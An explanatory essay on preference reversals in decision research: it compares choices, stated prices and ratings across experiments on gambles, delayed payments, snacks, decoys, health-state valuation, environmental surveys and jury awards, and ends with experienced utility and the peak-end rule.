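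Loomes and Pogrebna ran a much larger version with 184 people and real money. The safe bet offered an 80% chance of £12, and the long shot a 25% chance of £50. Because people often answer the same question differently when asked again, participants chose between each bet and each sum from £4 to £11 on four separate occasions, and between the two bets on eight. For example, if someone always took the long shot over £6 or less but £7 or more over the long shot, her choices implied a value of £6.50. Participants also stated a value for each bet four times, using a slider on a screen that never mentioned buying or selling.

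With stated values, 117 people showed a standard reversal and one showed the opposite kind. With values inferred from choices, the numbers were 12 and one. Circular choices therefore explain few of the reversals between bets, as Tversky and colleagues had said. The two methods could give very different results. Eighty-five people typically valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, yet took the safe bet all eight times.

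People overpriced both bets relative to their choices, as the contingent weighting model implies. The average value of the safe bet was £8.87 when people stated it and £8.18 when it was inferred from their choices. For the long shot, the averages were £18.32 and £6.55.

The long shot pays £12.50 on average, so by that standard the stated values were about £6 too high and the values implied by choices about £6 too low. People need not value a bet at its average payout, and choices against sums of £4 to £11 could not reveal values far outside that range. Still, these figures do not show that the prices, rather than the choices, are mistaken. Loomes and Pogrebna use the word "overvalued" but say they are agnostic about which answers show a person's true preferences.

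The stated values were also consistent. People who put a high value on this long shot tended to put a high value on a similar one (a rank correlation of 0.92). But the value someone stated for a long shot was only weakly correlated with the value that her own choices implied for the same bet (0.17). Whether or not pricing is a faulty measurement, it seems to rely on a different way of thinking from choosing.

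This experiment also answers an objection to the 1990 study, in which people who played for real money got whichever bet they had chosen or priced higher. Only the order of their prices mattered, so they had no financial reason to get the amounts right, and it was risky to conclude that the amounts were too high or too low. Loomes and Pogrebna used the procedure of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, which rewards accurate amounts, and people still overpriced the long shot.

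### When the choices are circular

The same method gives a different answer for delayed payments. Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, asked people to choose four times between imaginary payments of £1,600 in a year and a half and £2,500 in five years. Participants also chose four times between each payment and each of 11 immediate sums, from £400 to £1,400, and stated each payment's present value four times.

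Of the 102 people in the main analysis, 47 mostly chose the sooner payment but stated a higher value for the later one, and only one did the opposite. When Li and Loomes replaced the stated values with values inferred from choices, the numbers were still 38 and two. Ignoring differences of £25 or less reduced them to 29 and one. These last two comparisons don't use stated prices, so overpricing can't explain the reversals that remain. When people chose between each payment and various amounts of money, the inferred values of the two payments were about the same, roughly £900. Yet when they chose directly between the two payments, they took the sooner one 74% of the time.

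Tversky and colleagues had also applied their diagnostic test to delayed payments and classified only about 15% of the reversals as circular. Li and Loomes found two faults in the test that help explain the difference.

First, it ignores every reversal in which the sure sum does not fall between the two prices. This excluded almost two thirds of the reversals for delayed payments and nearly half of those for gambles. A different set of sums would have selected different reversals.

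Second, the test can never show that someone overpriced the safe bet or the sooner payment. Suppose a woman's choices imply that the later payment is worth £925 to her and the sooner one £875, but she states values of £1,250 and £1,150. The test compares each payment with a sum between her stated values, say £1,200, which she would take over either payment. It therefore classifies the later payment as overpriced and the sooner one as correctly priced, although she overpriced the sooner one by £275. The test also misses that her choices are circular. She would take the later payment over £900, £900 over the sooner payment, and the sooner payment over the later one. But £900 is below both of her stated values, so the test would not use it.

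These faults make the percentages in the table unreliable, including the 10% for circular choices. The main conclusion still holds for gambles, because Loomes and Pogrebna avoided both faults and still found few circular choices. It does not hold for delayed payments. There, the direct choices and the choices against money disagree, so an economist who gives priority to choices has to decide which ones to believe.

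Li and Loomes go further and question whether choice is the "gold standard" at all. Each method implies an annual discount rate, the rate at which a payment loses value as it moves into the future. They calculated these rates from the average answers:

| | £1,600 in 1.5 years | £2,500 in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stated values | 18.2% | 10.8% |
| Values inferred from choices | 49.1% | 22.9% |

Someone with a discount rate of 49% would give up £1,600 in eighteen months for about £880 today. If she could borrow at 20% a year, she would do better to keep the later payment and borrow against it. The discount rates implied by stated values are closer to those in ordinary economic life, so Li and Loomes suggest that choices may undervalue both payments, especially the sooner one. That would explain part of the apparent overpricing.

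The suggestion is tentative, partly because some people gave very high stated values, which pull the averages up. With medians, the rates for the sooner payment are about 32% and 47%, a much smaller gap, though the gap for the later payment hardly changes. A high discount rate may also just mean that someone is impatient. But the argument matters for governments that use surveys to decide how much weight to give future health or a future environment. If they take their discount rate from people's choices between imaginary payments, they may give the future too little weight.

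### Which answers predict choices?

Prices might still be the worse measurement in a more practical sense, if they predict what people will do less accurately. Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021), in *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*, tested this with snacks. In the first experiment, they asked people not to eat for three hours, then showed them 144 foods. One group rated how much they would like to eat each food, from 0 to 4. Another group stated how much they would pay for each food, from $0 to $4, under rules that made it best to state the true amount. Everyone then made 300 choices between pairs of foods, knowing they might get one of the foods they picked.

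People chose the food they had rated higher in 78.4% of choices, but the food they had offered to pay more for in only 71.8%. In a second experiment, run online with different foods, the gap was much smaller, at 73.6% against 71.3%.

A third group also gave ratings, but knew that the experimenters might pick two foods at random and give them the one they had rated higher. These ratings predicted choices no better than ratings given with nothing at stake. This is some evidence against Bernheim's worry that people won't think carefully about a question when nothing depends on their answer, at least when the question is how much they would like a snack.

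The prices probably did worse because people used less of the scale. In the first experiment, the average offer was only $1.09, and each person's offers varied much less than the ratings did. When two foods are worth $1.00 and $1.10 to someone, a small fluctuation in her offers can put them in the wrong order. When Hascher and colleagues left out pairs whose values were within half a point or 50 cents of each other, the gap in the first experiment shrank to 2.5 percentage points. Some people may also have misunderstood the rules for making offers, though the researchers explained them carefully.

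A shop can learn from customers' offers whether they will pay $2 for a bag of nuts, but it can't learn that from a rating of 3 out of 4. This test doesn't measure that advantage of prices.

The experiment shows that ratings are a good substitute for choices for predicting choices between snacks. It can't show that choices should count for more than stated prices, because Hascher and colleagues scored an answer as accurate when it agreed with the choice. A researcher who trusted prices more could use the same data and count each disagreement as a mistake in choosing.

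## Does choice have distortions of its own?

Slovic and colleagues attributed one distortion in choosing to the prominence effect, which Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). People give the most important feature of an option more weight when they choose than when they match. In the beach problem, one programme cleaned up the whole beach and the other cleaned up part of it for less money. The full clean-up did better in choosing than in matching.

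Suppose a woman thinks a complete clean-up is worth $300,000 a year more than a partial one, but it costs $500,000 more. If she has to fill in a cost, she must put a figure on the difference between the two beaches, and her figure will make the cheaper programme the better value. If she only has to choose, she can skip the calculation and take the cleaner beach. That rule is easy to follow, and she can easily justify it to herself and others because most people agree that a clean beach matters more than money. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic suggested both reasons for the effect.

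In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, Fischer and Hawkins (1993) found that the most important feature also counted heavily when people judged how strongly they preferred one option to another. It counted less in ratings, and least when people matched options or put a money value on them. Fischer and Hawkins concluded that people tend to use rules of thumb when asked which option is better and to calculate when asked for a number.

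These experiments don't show that choosers gave the beach too much weight. People who match may give it too little, especially if the missing figure is a cost, since answering in dollars draws their attention to money. And an official who must defend her decision in public has good reason to prefer one she can justify. The easy rule is harder to defend, because someone who followed it strictly would take the cleaner beach at any cost.

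### Comparing options side by side

People usually choose between options they can see together, but rate or price them one at a time. The comparison itself can change their answers. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. Some students saw two dictionaries, and others saw only one. The average prices appear in Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on rationality:

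| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen together | $19 | $27 |

Everyone named a price, so the response mode can't explain the reversal. Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Students who saw only one dictionary had to go by the cover, while those who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries.

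Hsee tested this explanation with two imaginary programmers. One had excellent grades and had written 10 programs in a certain computer language, while the other had mediocre grades and had written 70. Students said they had a much clearer idea of what the grades meant than of what the number of programs did. As Hsee predicted, they offered more to the candidate with better grades when they saw the candidates separately, and slightly more to the experienced candidate when they saw both. In each experiment, one of the two differences was small enough to be chance, but the shift between seeing the options alone and together was too large for that.

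This may also explain some of the reversals between bets. In *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien (2004) had people choose or price bets, either comparing them or considering each separately. People favoured the safe bet when they compared and the long shot when they didn't, whether choosing or pricing. When both tasks involved comparison, or neither did, the standard reversal disappeared. But comparison can't be the whole explanation, because replacing money prizes with cinema passes and trips also reduced reversals without changing whether people saw the bets together.

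Defenders of choice can reply that comparison often reveals a difference that matters. Hsee (1998) found that when people saw only one set of dinnerware, they judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. The larger set is at least as good, since its owner can throw the broken pieces away, and people who saw both sets realised this. The side-by-side judgement is clearly the better evidence in this case.

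Many real decisions are comparative too, as when shoppers look along a shelf or employers read a pile of applications. But someone with a single job offer and a deadline has nothing to compare it with. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein reviewed a large number of these reversals and argue that the reversals matter for decisions in ordinary life.

It is not always clear whether to trust a choice or a rating. In 1992 Bazerman, Loewenstein and White asked people about possible settlements of a dispute between neighbours. When people compared two settlements, most preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each, but when they rated the settlements one at a time, most rated the equal split higher. People who compare can see that the unequal settlement pays them $100 more. But someone who accepts it may go on resenting the neighbour's $800 without ever thinking about the $500 she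 turned down.

Companies face the same problem when they study their customers. Nowlis and Simonson (2006) found, in *Attribute-Task Compatibility as a Determinant of Consumer Preference Reversals*, that features which are easy to compare, such as those given as numbers, can count for more when shoppers choose between brands than when they rate how likely they would be to buy each one. The two methods can therefore favor different brands, though marketing researchers have traditionally expected them to favor the same one. For example, a shopper who sees two microwaves at $180 and $220 notices the $40 difference, while a shopper who rates only the $220 one may judge it mostly by its brand.

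The first shopper is right to notice the $40, which is real money. But manufacturers can also print numbers that are easy to compare and make little difference in the kitchen, and a shopper choosing between two boxes may also give those too much weight. Comparison improves a choice when it draws attention to a feature the person has reason to care about, such as the number of entries in the dictionary.

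### Watching people decide

In 1989 Schkade and Johnson used computers to trace how people looked at information about bets while choosing, pricing and rating them. Choosing took much less time than pricing or rating. People choosing often compared the bets directly, while those giving prices or ratings tended to consider one bet at a time. Those giving prices or ratings often began with a number suggested by the scale and then adjusted it. These starting points were closely related to how often preference reversals occurred. When Schkade and Johnson manipulated the starting points, reversals between pricing and rating became less common.

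People may choose faster than they price because they put less thought into choosing. That would be a problem for Bernheim, who wants economists to defer to choices because people make them to benefit themselves. But choosing is also easier. Most people can tell which of two suitcases is heavier faster than they can estimate the weight of either, and they are more likely to be right. The experiments show that people choose and price in different ways, which makes it less surprising that their answers conflict, but they don't show which way is better.

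### Decoys and market prices

Suppose someone is deciding between a five-star restaurant 25 minutes away and a four-star restaurant 15 minutes away. She then learns of a one-star restaurant that is also 15 minutes away. It is no better than the four-star restaurant, so it shouldn't affect her decision. Yet in one experiment, adding this decoy raised the share of people who preferred the four-star restaurant to the five-star one from 33% to 63%.

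Other people in the experiment stated how much they would pay for dinner at each restaurant. Only 2% would pay more at the four-star restaurant than at the five-star one without the decoy, and 6% would with it. The experiment is one of 22 studies in *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences...*, a paper in *Management Science*. Across these studies, changes in context generally affected choices more than stated prices.

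Nearly everyone would pay more for the better restaurant, so the decoy may have had little chance to change which one they priced higher. This objection doesn't apply to a later experiment with two apartments, one renovated more recently and the other closer to work. A decoy raised the share of people choosing the renovated apartment from 19% to 43%. The share who would pay more rent for it was 44% without the decoy and 39% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

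People also chose differently when asked what to give up instead of what to take. One lottery ticket offered a 50% chance of 50 cents, worth 25 cents on average. The other offered an 80% chance of $1.50 and a 20% chance of losing 10 cents, worth $1.18 on average. When people picked a ticket to receive, 93% took the second. When they owned both and had to give one up, only 58% kept the second. Yet people priced the second ticket higher at least 90% of the time, whether they were buying or selling. Some of those who gave up the second ticket may have misread the question and named the one they wanted to keep, a mistake that is harder to make when setting a price.

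The researchers suggest this happens because a question about money makes people think of what similar things cost, so the other options on the list matter less. If so, stated prices should lose their advantage when the options differ only in ways that have little to do with market prices. The researchers tested this with apartments that differed in distance to a supermarket and length of commute. A decoy raised the share of people choosing one apartment from 49% to 65%, and the share who would pay more for it from 48% to 57%. The two increases did not differ significantly.

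Stable answers can still be inaccurate. In another experiment, British participants imagined moving to an American city where apartments rented for either $1.50 or $3.00 per square foot. The median rent they would pay for a 475-square-foot apartment was $712.50 in the cheaper city and $1,425 in the more expensive one, exactly the area multiplied by the local rate. Many participants seem to have calculated the apartment's market rent, and a decoy has no effect on that calculation. It makes sense not to offer more than the going rate, but an answer reached this way is weak evidence of how much someone wants the apartment.

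### When noise looks like a preference

People sometimes pick the option they like less, through inattention or a slip. This can make their choices misleading even if their preferences never change.

Many people prefer 16 francs for certain to an 80% chance of 21 francs, but prefer a 20% chance of 21 francs to a 25% chance of 16 francs. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. Under expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of decisions under risk, the value of each bet is the utility of its prize multiplied by the chance of winning, so dividing both chances by four shouldn't change which bet is better. Economists call this switch the common ratio effect, and many take it as evidence that people especially value certainty.

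McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, argue that noise could produce the same pattern. Let d be the difference in utility between the sure 16 francs and the 80% chance of 21. In the second pair the difference is only d/4, so mistakes are more likely. A common model puts the probability of choosing the better option at

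1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

If d is 2, a woman takes the sure 16 francs 88% of the time, but she takes the safer option in the second pair only 62% of the time. An experimenter who compared these percentages would find a common ratio effect, even though the woman prefers the safer option in both pairs.

McGranaghan and colleagues asked for valuations instead. They asked people what sure sum would be as good as a given bet. They also asked what sum would be as good as the bet if the chances of getting the sum and of winning the bet were both divided by the same number. Under expected utility theory, the two answers should be the same. Symmetrical noise may change either answer, but it should not make one higher more often than the other. In an online experiment with 900 people, they found no systematic preference of the kind that the common ratio effect suggests. They then gave the same people choices,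 and showed that noise can produce the effect even in people without such a preference.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that choices need a stricter test. They count a common ratio effect only if more than half choose the sure sum in the first pair and more than half choose the riskier bet in the second. The woman in the example would count as consistent, because 88% and 62% are both above half. Blavatskyy and colleagues (2023), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, had found the effect in 59% of 143 experimental designs and its opposite in about 10%. Under the stricter test, Echenique and Tserenjigmid still found it in 41% and its opposite in 7%. In the choices McGranaghan and colleagues collected, which covered less traditional bets, the effect and its opposite were each found in 10%.

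They also show that noise can bias average valuations. Suppose the utility of a sum is its square root, and a bet is worth 16 francs to someone, a utility of 4. If noise adds 1 to that utility or subtracts 1 from it, she values the bet at 25 francs or 9, which averages 17. If both chances are halved, the same noise is twice as large relative to the utilities, and she answers 36 francs or 4, which averages 20. The averages differ although her preference has not changed. McGranaghan and colleagues recognised this problem, and it is one reason to count how often one valuation exceeds the other. But that method depends on assumptions about how the errors in the two answers are related.

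Single valuations are less reliable still. In *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2026) had 252 people value bets in four ways that should all give the same order. One pair was a 2% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $3. Most people valued the first more highly when asked what amount, won with a 20% chance, would be as good as the bet, but the second more highly when asked what chance of winning $30 would be as good. Each of the four methods gave a different overall pattern. Shubatt and Yang conclude that differences between valuations can still be informative if the two tasks are equally difficult, and paired valuations like those of McGranaghan and colleagues meet this condition.

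Repeating and timing choices can also make them more informative. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students choose between two bets in each of 18 pairs, 11 times per pair. They inferred that a student preferred A to B only if, for every length of time, she had picked A within that time at least as often as B. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better, so someone who picks A six times slowly and B five times quickly may prefer B. The method identified a preference in almost 90% of cases, and these preferences often showed the common ratio effect. If the students followed expected utility theory, no pattern of noise in the broad class of models the researchers considered could explain this result.

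The effect may nevertheless be specific to choosing. In *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, the most common choices showed the usual switch from the safer option to the riskier one, but the most common happiness ratings favoured the safer option throughout.

When O'Donoghue and colleagues allowed for noise, people comparing a sure sum with a bet that had two possible outcomes tended to be more cautious in choices than in valuations. When the bet had three possible outcomes, they tended to be more cautious in valuations. Economists therefore can't correct for the difference between choices and valuations by assuming that choosing always makes people more cautious.

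## Is any way of asking the right one in itself?

Many psychologists conclude from these experiments that equivalent ways of asking produce different rankings because each draws attention to different features of the options. They also argue that people have no stored ranking that could show which of these is right. On this view, no way of asking is the correct one, and choosing has no more authority than pricing or rating.

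### Preferences formed while answering

Someone can find out which of two stones is heavier by putting them on opposite sides of a balance or by weighing each on a scale. Both methods give the same order because each stone has a weight. Tversky and colleagues point out that procedure invariance treats preferences like weights, which exist before anyone measures them.

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic borrows a joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate three views of preference. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them, like someone who has preferences and reports them with some error. Another calls them as they are, like someone who knows what she prefers the way she knows her multiplication tables. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the third umpire, because people often form a preference while they are answering.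 Psychologists call this a constructed preference.

In a 1975 study, Slovic asked people to adjust pairs of options until they were equally good, such as baseball players described by batting average and home runs, or typists described by speed and accuracy. In a later session, the same people chose between the options they had made equal. If matching had uncovered a stored preference, they should have had no reason to favour either, but they tended to pick the option that was better on the more important feature. The gap between matching and choice can be even larger than it was for the beach clean-up. In a road safety problem, 67% of people chose a programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life, while only 4% of the answers to the matching task implied a preference for it.

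There is also direct evidence that the question changes what people look at. Schkade and Johnson's computer records show that people whose prices contradicted their choices spent a larger share of their time on the prizes when pricing than when choosing. People whose answers agreed showed little difference. In an experiment that Irwin, Slovic and others published in 1993, 41% of subjects chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer. Slovic suggests this happened because cleaner air is the nobler choice, while computers have familiar prices.

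This doesn't mean that people make up every preference on the spot. Slovic is writing about important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar decisions, such as those about jobs, surgery or gambles. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, says only that people "do not always have well-defined values". A woman who has taken her coffee black for twenty years doesn't need to work out each morning how she likes it. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a reply from marketing research, argues that psychologists have taken the idea of made-up preferences too far and that inherent preferences are everywhere.

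The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described the disagreement in a 1991 paper subtitled "Is There Anything in There?" Some researchers assume that people have a ready answer to almost any question about what they value. Others assume that people have a few basic values and must work out the rest when someone asks. Fischhoff warned that researchers can read too much or too little into an answer, depending on which assumption they make.

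### What disagreement can't show

Two ways of asking can give conflicting answers even when there is a right answer, and one of them can be more accurate than the other. In the experiment by Slovic and colleagues on the market values of companies, students who predicted in dollars put Chevron above Dow Chemical, and students who predicted in ranks put Dow above Chevron. Dow was in fact worth more, $16.9 billion against $16.2 billion. Over all twelve companies, though, the average dollar predictions came closer to the true order (a rank correlation of 0.77, against 0.63 for the ranks). With preferences, nobody can look up the right answer to see which way of asking comes closer.

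Different ways of asking also agree more than the research on reversals might suggest. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*, describe a study of 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum, who judged up to 19 public problems each, such as the threat to peregrine falcons from pollution. Some said how much they would pay for a solution. Others rated their political support for it, the importance of the problem, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. Across 37 problems, the correlations between the four average rankings ran from 0.76 to 0.87. Kahneman and colleagues therefore write an answer as

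X = A + S + e,

where A is how good or bad the thing strikes people as being, S is whatever is peculiar to the way of asking, and e is error. They find that A usually matters much more than S.

This helps explain why reversals are so easy to produce in the laboratory. A safe bet and a long shot that pay nearly the same on average have similar overall appeal, so a modest difference in S can reverse their order. It also suggests that the last umpire exaggerates, since four different questions would be unlikely to give such similar rankings if people had no preferences before being asked.

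The agreement is between averages of large groups, and a single person's answers agree less well. In another study that Kahneman and colleagues cite, the typical correlation between one person's ratings and the sums she would pay was 0.51. A itself can also change with the comparison. When people judged each problem before seeing the other, they expected more satisfaction from helping coral reefs than from fighting a blood cancer (3.5 against 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 6). When they judged each after seeing the other, they expected less (3.1 against 3.8). For this reason Kahneman and colleagues say that people have attitudes to these things, not preferences in the economists' sense.

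Even if the psychologists are right that people have no stored preferences, it doesn't follow that all answers are equally good, because people can construct preferences well or badly. A preference someone forms after misreading the odds is worse than one she forms after reading them correctly, even if she had no preference beforehand.

The psychologists who developed the idea accept this. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (1999), Payne, Bettman and Schkade compare measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, and propose a "building code" to guard against faults. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic had made the same comparison in *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993). They recommended that surveys break a hard question into aspects, have people weigh each one, and then combine the results. Slovic even says that "truth ultimately resides in the process, rather than in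 the outcome".

But weighing aspects one by one is also a way of asking. It draws attention to the aspects the analyst has listed, so it needs to be justified, just as choosing does.

The argument does show that an answer can't be right just because it is a choice, a price, or a rating. Someone who thinks one way of asking is better has to name a standard that doesn't come from the answers in dispute. Bernheim, who agrees that people construct their preferences, judges each way of asking by whether its purpose matches the policymaker's.

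### Five possible standards

Researchers use at least five others, often without saying so:

- Coherence: the answers fit together, so that nobody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This presupposes that the person's values can be combined into a single order.
- Stability: the answers stay the same when someone asks again, or when the details of the question change in ways that shouldn't matter. This presupposes that the person's view hasn't really changed, and that what stays the same is the thing the researcher wants to know.
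- Prediction: the answers foretell what people will do. This presupposes that what they do later is the right thing to measure against.
- Later experience: people who get what their answers favour find it better to live with. This presupposes that how life feels is what matters, and that someone can measure it.
- Reflective approval: people stand by the answer after seeing the conflict and thinking it over. This presupposes that thinking improves a judgement and doesn't merely produce a different one.

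Coherence alone can't settle a preference reversal. The woman who took the safe bet but priced the long shot at $15 could become coherent by changing either her choice or her prices. Slovic reports that Chu and Chu in 1990 and Cox and Grether in 1994 eliminated reversals between bets, using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People may have discovered what they had preferred all along, or the penalties may have taught them to prefer something definite. The psychologist David Krantz doubts that coherence is the right aim, because people have goals that no common measure can combine, and there may be nothing for them to maximise.

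Prediction is a more practical test, but researchers usually check predictions against choices, as in the snack experiment. This favours choices, just as checking predictions against people's later ratings would favour ratings.

Payne and colleagues argue that the "building code" for measuring preferences should depend on whether the aim is to predict choices or to design policy. A company that wants to forecast sales should ask its questions under the conditions of a shop, including the hurry and the distracting labels. A government that wants to design a policy people would endorse has reason to remove the hurry and distractions. The company and the government may need different answers from the same person without either being mistaken.

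### Valuing states of health

In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost. To compare a migraine drug with a cancer drug, it uses the quality-adjusted life year, a year of life multiplied by a number for the person's state of health. That number is 1 for perfect health and 0 for being dead, so ten years in a state valued at 0.7 count as seven quality-adjusted life years. Patients describe their health in a short questionnaire, the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. Each of the five questions has five possible answers, so there are 3,125 states to value.

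Researchers could ask people to mark each health state on a scale from 0 to 100. NICE's manual, as reproduced in its *Modular update*, instead requires values that come from the general public and from "a choice-based method". The usual method is the time trade-off. A person imagines living ten years with an illness and chooses between that and a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the person can't decide. If that happens at seven years, the health state is worth 0.7.

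The manual acknowledges that different methods give different values, and it prefers a single questionnaire to keep evaluations consistent. Consistency is a good reason to use one method throughout, but it doesn't show which method to use. Health economists usually add that the health service has to trade length of life against quality of life, so the public should answer a question that involves the same trade-off. This is close to Bernheim's standard that the question should match the decision. In 2006, David Parkin and Nancy Devlin disputed the preference for choice-based methods and made a case for rating scales.

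The name "choice-based" is also partly misleading, because a time trade-off uses choices to reach a matching answer, the number of healthy years that are as good as ten years of illness. People who match and people who choose can give the same features very different weights, as the road safety problem shows. The years that a person gives up also come at the end of her life. If she cares little about the distant future, she will give them up easily, and her answer will make the illness look worse than she thinks it is.

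These numbers can greatly change how cost-effective a drug appears. Rowen, Mukuria, Bray and colleagues (2026) used time trade-offs to obtain the new values in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*. In April 2026, NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* proposed using them to replace values from the early 1990s. When analysts reworked 39 past decisions with the new values, the cost of an extra quality-adjusted year fell by a median of 12% for cancer drugs. It rose by a median of 59% for drugs that relieve conditions such as migraine and psoriasis without prolonging life. The new values treat many illnesses as less bad, so they give more weight to keeping ill people alive and less to relieving their symptoms.

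*NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article for the British drug industry's trade association, reports that NICE confirmed the change on 27 August 2026. NICE's proposed changes to its manual did not alter the rule about choice-based methods. Both the old and new values came from time trade-offs, so comparing them doesn't show what a switch to rating scales would do. The differences come from newer opinions, a finer questionnaire and better statistics. But they show that how researchers question the public matters to people with migraine or psoriasis.

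### A vote or a price for nature

Nobody buys or sells the survival of a seabird colony, so economists who want to put a value on it often ask people what they would pay. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, NOAA, the American agency responsible for the oceans, asked a panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether such surveys were reliable enough to use in court. In its 1993 report, the panel preferred a yes or no vote on a programme with a stated cost to an open question about the most someone would pay.

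Its reasons were that people are used to voting on public programmes and have little to gain by voting dishonestly. Defenders of the method add that answers to such questions have often predicted the results of real referendums fairly well. The method is therefore judged by whether people answer honestly and how well their answers predict votes.

To get a value from votes, researchers give different groups different costs and see how the share of yes votes falls as the cost rises. These values are much higher than those from open questions. Kahneman and colleagues think this has little to do with honesty, because the same thing happens with questions of fact. In a study that Green, Jacowitz and others published in 1998, some people estimated the height of California's tallest redwood without any prompt, while others first said whether it was taller or shorter than a given figure. The researchers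 asked about paying to save 50,000 seabirds a year in the same two ways. For both kinds of question, many more people said "more than that" to a high figure than the unprompted answers would predict. Yes or no answers implied averages about three times as high as open answers for questions of fact, and about four times as high for questions about payment. People have no motive to lie about a redwood, so the figure in the question seems to influence them directly.

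When people then named their own sum for the seabirds, the average was $20 if the first question had mentioned $5 and $143 if it had mentioned $400.

Surveys of this kind also tend to fail a test of coherence that the panel considered essential: people should pay noticeably more to save more. In a well-known 1992 study, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds a year from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and respond to that. Quantity affects people's answers more when the question makes it easy to judge, though still less than economic theory requires.

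A yes or no vote may therefore be the best way to forecast a referendum with the same wording and the same cost. Kahneman and colleagues say that researchers can't infer more than that from such a vote. They would rather have experts and politicians agree on dollar values for a few imaginary cases of damage, and then ask the public only where a new case ranks among them.

### Outrage and dollars

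When American civil juries order a company to pay punitive damages, they have to name a sum. In 1998, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein gave 899 adults eligible for jury service short accounts of people injured by products. Each person judged ten of the 28 cases. Some rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, some rated how severely the company should be punished, and some named an award in dollars.

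The table shows how much of the variation in each kind of answer came from differences between the cases. The rest came from differences between the people and from noise. The last column gives the same measure, calculated from the rank order of each person's answers.

| Answer | Original answers | Rank order |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 29% | 42% |
| Punishment | 49% | 58% |
| Dollar award | 6% | 51% |

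People agreed fairly well about which cases were worse, even when they answered in dollars, but they had very different ideas of what a large sum was. Averaging over a big enough group hides these differences, but a jury has only twelve members. When the researchers simulated juries of that size, the rank correlation between their awards was just 0.42.

The criterion here is stability from one group of jurors to another, because a company's penalty shouldn't depend on who happens to sit on the jury. By that standard, ratings are much better than dollar awards. But ratings of outrage were the same whether the injury was mild or severe, and the law often punishes people for the harm they cause as well as for how badly they behaved. Ratings of punishment reflected the harm and were even more stable than ratings of outrage. Only dollar awards rose with the size of the company, which matters because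 a sum that ruins a small firm may be trivial to a large one. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that jurors should say how severe the punishment should be and a judge should convert that into dollars.

Under their proposal, the verdict would still depend on how the court asks. In another experiment, people who judged only one of two cases gave a median award of $5 million for a business fraud and $2 million for a child seriously hurt because of a faulty safety cap. Among people who judged both cases, the medians were $0.5 million for the fraud and $2.5 million for the child. Later data showed similar effects in ratings of outrage and punishment.

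Kahneman and colleagues think that judgements based on a wider comparison are generally more rational, and that this is a reason to ask people to choose between options instead of judging them one at a time. They add that the benefit depends on the comparison being broad and impartially chosen. A lawyer for the fraudulent company, for example, would choose to have its case compared with the injured child's, because the fraud would seem less serious beside it.

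## Should experience overrule choice?

Another way to judge an outcome is by how it feels to live through, whatever people chose or said beforehand. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) argued in *Back to Bentham?* that economists had been wrong to give up this standard. They use "experienced utility" to mean how good or bad an outcome feels, following the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Economists now mostly use "utility" to mean the weight an outcome has in people's decisions, which the paper calls "decision utility".

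In their example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses. An economist who looked only at his choices would conclude that the toasters are equally good for him.

### Adding up moments

The theory starts from momentary feeling, or instant utility, which people can report on the spot by turning a dial or giving a number. The total utility of an episode is the sum of these feelings over time. If u(t) is how someone feels at time t, with 0 for a neutral feeling, the simplest version is

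total utility = ∫ u(t) dt.

Remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges the episode to have been, which can differ from how it felt at the time. Suppose a man exposed to loud drilling rates his discomfort every five minutes, giving 2, 5 and 8 one day and 2, 5, 8 and 4 another. In a 1992 study, Varey and Kahneman showed people series like these and asked how bad each episode was overall. Their judgements closely followed the average of the worst rating and the last one, a pattern known as the peak-end rule. By this rule, the second day would be judged less bad than the first, even though it had the same discomfort plus an extra period of it.

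| | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total discomfort, counting each rating for five minutes | 75 | 95 |
| Average of worst and last ratings | 8 | 6 |

The second episode contains everything in the first plus five more minutes of discomfort, but people judged it much less unpleasant.

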